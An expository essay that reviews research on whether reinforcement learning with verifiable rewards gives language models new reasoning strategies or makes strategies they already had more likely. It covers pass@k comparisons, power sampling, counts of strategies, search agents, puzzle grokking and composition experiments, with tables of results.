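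## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies or makes old ones likelier

Researchers disagree about whether training teaches an ability or only brings it out, and they have argued most about reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. Models trained this way solve many more problems at the first attempt. They may have gained new strategies or may more often choose good strategies they already had.

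Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, scores the model's outputs. The base model is the model before this training.

### How the training works

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each of 200 rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and a program gave each answer one point if its final result was correct and none otherwise.

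The training software then compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer scores 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The software adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The full method, called GRPO, also rescales the differences and limits how far one update can move the probabilities. The training uses no worked solutions, and a correct guess gets the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

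If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every score equals the average and the problem has no effect on the weights. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves some of the time. In 200 rounds, Cheng and colleagues' model went through the 48,000 problems about twice, making about 34 attempts at each. A problem that it solved once in a thousand attempts had only about a 3 per cent chance of affecting the weights.

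Rare successes would give a weak signal even with unlimited attempts. Let z be the network's internal score for a correct answer relative to the alternatives, so that the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then p increases with z at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about one in a million when it succeeds once in a million attempts.

### Base models catch up

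Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against the claim that reinforcement learning adds new strategies, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models matched or beat them when k was large. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on, and the base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can achieve. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's answers, unlike RLVR, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

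Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. MATH500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions, CodeContests contains programming problems, and BoxNet is a type of puzzle.

| Test | Base model, 1 attempt | After RLVR, 1 attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | After RLVR, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
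| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Training improved the first attempt on all six tests. With 1,024 attempts, it lowered coverage on three tests and raised it on three. For Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, training on the same problems lowered coverage on four tests and raised it on two.

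Some of these differences reveal little about reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 68 per cent of them right within four attempts and nearly all within 1,024. The base model scored 69 per cent with four attempts, so its perfect coverage shows only that its answers varied.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so the fall in 2024 amounts to two problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, which is close to what guessing would produce. In 2025 the trained model gained two problems, solving one 24 times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a difference of this size would arise by chance half the time in either year. They also cite Xumeng Wen and colleagues,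 who found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison between base and trained models.

CodeContests provides better evidence, because a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. It solved 12 CodeContests problems that the base model never solved, and failed on 22 that the base model had solved. One of those 22 problems was to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model got it right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including one in which it sorted the list first. After training, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow. On another problem, successes rose from none to 74. Chance can't explain either change. The same training raised accuracy at the first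 attempt from 19.7 to 31.6 per cent, so average accuracy can improve a great deal while a model loses a strategy it used to find easily.

### Similar results without training

If RLVR mainly makes likely answers likelier, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a method called power sampling. The method aims to choose each whole answer with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

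Lowering the temperature, the usual way to favour likely text, applies the power to each token separately, which can give the opposite result from applying it to whole answers. Suppose a model can begin a solution by substituting, which leads to one continuation with a probability of 40 per cent, or by expanding, which leads to three with 20 per cent each. Expanding is the likelier first move, at 60 per cent, so applying a fourth power to each token makes the model expand 84 per cent of the time. Applying the fourth power to whole answers makes it substitute 84 per cent of the time, because substituting leads to the likeliest complete answer.

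No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions. It always keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and sometimes keeps it even when it doesn't. After ten such revisions, the model moves to the next block. The method uses no verifier and leaves the weights unchanged.

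| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to RLVR on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the training had not included. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, RLVR on mathematics lowered the programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, while power sampling raised it to 73.2. Most of the improvement in the table came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling also kept the base model's high coverage over many attempts, while the trained model's coverage levelled off.

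Karan and Du estimate that their method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, inference compute can replace some training compute, but the extra computation must be repeated for every answer. The result is good evidence that these training runs added little that the base model's probabilities didn't already contain. It may not hold for the much longer and more varied runs behind the leading models. Power sampling can't help when the base model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

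### Fewer strategies, and some unseen ones

Coverage counts solved problems without distinguishing the strategies used. To compare strategies directly, Cheng and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 240 questions, 16 from the Qwen base model and 16 from the version trained on mathematics. A language model described the main strategy in each response and grouped the responses to each question by strategy, without being shown which model had written them. A stronger language model checked the results. Working through every case and simplifying the problem algebraically counted as different strategies, but differences in notation or arithmetic did not count.

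After training, the mean number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. In eight of its 16 responses, the base model kept the numbers in a sorted list and found the nearest value by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be searched. In six it compared all the pairs, and in two it sorted the positions by value. Training led the model to use binary search, one of its existing strategies, in all 16 responses.

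In 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7 per cent), the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One question, for example, was to find where one pattern occurs in a text within a certain distance of another. The base model compared all the pairs of positions in all 16 responses. The trained model did so in five and used binary search in the other 11.

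Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model lacks a strategy. A strategy that it uses in 5 per cent of its responses has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16. A second batch from the base model would therefore also contain some strategies that look new. A standard estimate of the chance that the next response uses an unseen strategy is the number of strategies seen exactly once, divided by the number of responses. If each question had an average of one strategy seen exactly once, about 6 per cent of further responses from the base model would also count as new, which is about half of the 12.7 per cent.

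The results on the question about patterns are more convincing than the overall percentage. The base model used binary search in none of its 16 responses, so its rate is probably below 17 per cent, while the trained model's was 69 per cent. But the base model already knew binary search, since it used it in half of its responses to the question about differences. Training taught it to apply a familiar technique to a question where it had rarely or never used it.

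Sampling settings can also determine whether a strategy appears. Cheng and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 5 per cent. A strategy that must begin with one of these tokens can never appear, however many responses the model writes. A small change in the weights can move the token above the cut-off and make the strategy possible.

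### How reweighting can widen coverage

A model can solve more problems within a given number of attempts without gaining any strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. If training continues for long enough with only a slight penalty for departing from the base model, it keeps the set S of strategies that similar training problems favoured most. It removes the others and preserves the relative probabilities of those that remain:

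P(strategy after training) = P(strategy before training) / P(S before training)

Suppose that on a certain problem the base model checks every case in 89.9 per cent of attempts, sorts the data in 10 per cent, and uses a symmetry argument in 0.1 per cent. Only the symmetry argument works, so the base model has a 9.5 per cent chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts. If the training problems rewarded both sorting and symmetry, the trained model uses only those two strategies, in the same ratio as before. It then uses symmetry in 0.1/10.1, or about 1 per cent, of attempts, and its chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts rises to 63 per cent. If the training problems rewarded only sorting, the trained model never uses symmetry and never solves the problem.

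Whether coverage rises or falls therefore depends on whether the training problems reward the strategies that a test needs. With k attempts, problems with a success rate near 1/k again matter most. BoxNet fits this explanation, since the base model seldom solved it and coverage rose by half. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it shows that reweighting them would be enough to explain wider coverage without ruling out that RLVR sometimes adds new ones.

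### Agents that search in several rounds

More attempts can't replace a step that depends on an earlier result. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search tool must look up the film before it knows whom to look up next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies both the number of attempts, k, and the number of search rounds allowed in each, T. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds within T rounds.

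Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that each took two searches. In half of them, the second search depended on the result of the first. The model was then tested on 100 new questions with dependent searches. Given 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, it solved 81 after training and 77 before. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed, and missed one that the base model had solved. On the first attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse, with the trained model ahead on the first attempt and the base model ahead over many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent could do.

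The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If training had no effect and each of the six questions was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22 per cent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained agent gained three and lost three, so several results can change by luck. A question that the base model solves in 1 per cent of attempts has a 53 per cent chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the base model might have solved some of the five with another 64. In a variant that also rewarded unusual searches, the agent gained four questions and lost three. These results all come from one fairly small model, which searched only ten paragraphs per question.

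Zhai and colleagues have stronger evidence about imitation. They trained another copy of the model to imitate worked examples for the same 200 questions, and it solved 73 of the 100. RLVR solved nine questions that imitation missed, while imitation solved one that RLVR missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Imitation also reduced the average number of different search sequences in 64 attempts from 40.1 to 14.7, whereas RLVR raised it slightly to 45.5. So RLVR doesn't always reduce variety, though it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

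Both versions of the agent stopped improving much after two rounds, so training did not teach it to search in longer chains. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting strategies that the base model already had. They formally define the limit of an agent's abilities by what it can solve with unlimited attempts, but almost any model could solve nearly everything that way. The claim that training extended the limit therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

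### Problems without a single success

The best evidence that RLVR can do more comes from problems that the base model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented new puzzles and a new programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen the solutions. A program in this language can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one at the end, and choose its next instruction based on the colour it removed. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept the tapes that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

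Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This helped for about 100 updates before stalling, with fewer than 1 per cent of programs passing every test, so they went back to rewarding only perfect programs. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more updates and then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family.

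Each update used 768 attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, a correct program would turn up about once in 1,300 updates. At one in a thousand, it would turn up in about half of them. Partial credit therefore only had to make complete solutions common enough for ordinary RLVR to find and reinforce, rather than teach the model a complete solution itself.

Even 12,800 failures do not prove that the base model could never have solved a puzzle, because they are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02 per cent. But a network with random weights could also solve one in principle.

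RLVR can turn a practically impossible solution into a reliable one by making each of its parts likelier. Raising the probability of each token from 90 to 99 per cent made the 500-token proof feasible in the same way. The base model may already have been likely to produce each part, but it would almost never have produced them all together. The word "reweighting" covers both this case and one where the model already finds the complete solution once in ten attempts, although the practical difference is enormous.

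Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the score for partial success rose a little, but the model never wrote a perfect program. Sun and colleagues also tried a curriculum, a sequence of training problems that leads up to the hard ones. The model mastered the target family after practising on puzzles about recognising other colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Partial credit and a curriculum both give the model information that a mark of right or wrong lacks. People have to supply that information, so computation alone did not produce the new strategy in Sun and colleagues' work.

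### Amplifying, composing and acquiring

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, so the question has no general answer. Qu suggests measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each part when told which part to do next.

If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RLVR can amplify them. If it can do each part but almost never combines them correctly, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do one of the parts, it has to learn that part, probably from examples. The crossover that Yue and colleagues found is typical of amplification, which helps most when the model gets few attempts.

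Qu describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues as an example of composition. They taught a model functions such as f and g separately, without showing it f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of the other, and this skill carried over to new settings.

Qu's own experiment uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both, and a program checks every intermediate string. Qu prepared three small models in six ways and then gave each the same 150 updates of RLVR. The table gives the first-attempt success rate on 150 new problems before and after RLVR.

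| Examples before RLVR | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

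The models that had learned F and G separately could carry out either one almost perfectly, but none of them solved any mixed problem in 64 attempts at each. RLVR helped only Gemma. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before RLVR began, and these few successes were apparently enough to start the learning. RLVR can therefore teach the combination only if the model knows the parts and also happens to solve a mixed problem now and then.

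A hundred examples of mixed sequences made a large difference to models that already knew G and none to models that did not, which supports the distinction between composing and acquiring. But the models that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed sequences complicate this distinction. They still failed almost every time when Qu asked them for G alone, yet they sometimes used G correctly within a sequence, and RLVR improved them. Qu's measure therefore classed them as lacking a necessary part that they could evidently perform in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that testing the parts predicts RLVR's effect better than counting complete solutions does.

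The boundary between amplifying and composing is also gradual. Gemma's rare successes could count as complete solutions for RLVR to amplify, or as accidents that let Gemma learn to compose. People can divide the solution to a natural problem into parts in many ways, and a model may fail a test of one part only because of how the test is worded.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning to language models that had not finished their initial training on text. This improved results both with one attempt and with many. When they first trained a model on worked solutions, as is usual, reinforcement learning mostly concentrated its answers on fewer possibilities. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the training that precedes RLVR.

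### Whether a new combination is a new operation

Like any training, RLVR changes the program but not the elementary step. It is harder to say whether a model that learns to apply F and then G has gained a new operation. One could argue that it has not, because F followed by G contains only F and G. But by that reasoning no program could ever do anything new, because every program consists of a few kinds of machine instruction.

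Counting steps, as Pylyshyn proposed, separates the cases better. In the question about patterns in a text, suppose each pattern occurs 10,000 times. Comparing all the pairs of positions takes 100 million comparisons, while a binary search for each position takes about 140,000 in total. The gap widens as the text gets longer, because the first count grows with the square of the number of positions and the second grows only slightly faster than the number of positions. Binary search is therefore a different procedure, even though it only compares numbers and halves lists. With Qu's sequences, the models learned to go correctly from one operation to the next, which was essential for solving the problems, but carrying out four operations still took four steps.

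A trained model may also be able to combine what it has learned in new ways. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside boxes. Some of the training problems had a moving box, others had gravity, and others had several balls or several boxes. The trained model then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two of these features, which the base model had almost never solved. It still failed nearly all the problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path for ever. Sun and colleagues suggest that the combinations were easier because a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code without a new idea.

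Reinforcement learning does not always need a base model that already knows the parts of a solution. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Every game had a winner, so even its earliest, almost random moves produced a training signal. But a language model that can't solve any part of a mathematics problem gets zero reward on every attempt, so it has no such signal to learn from.
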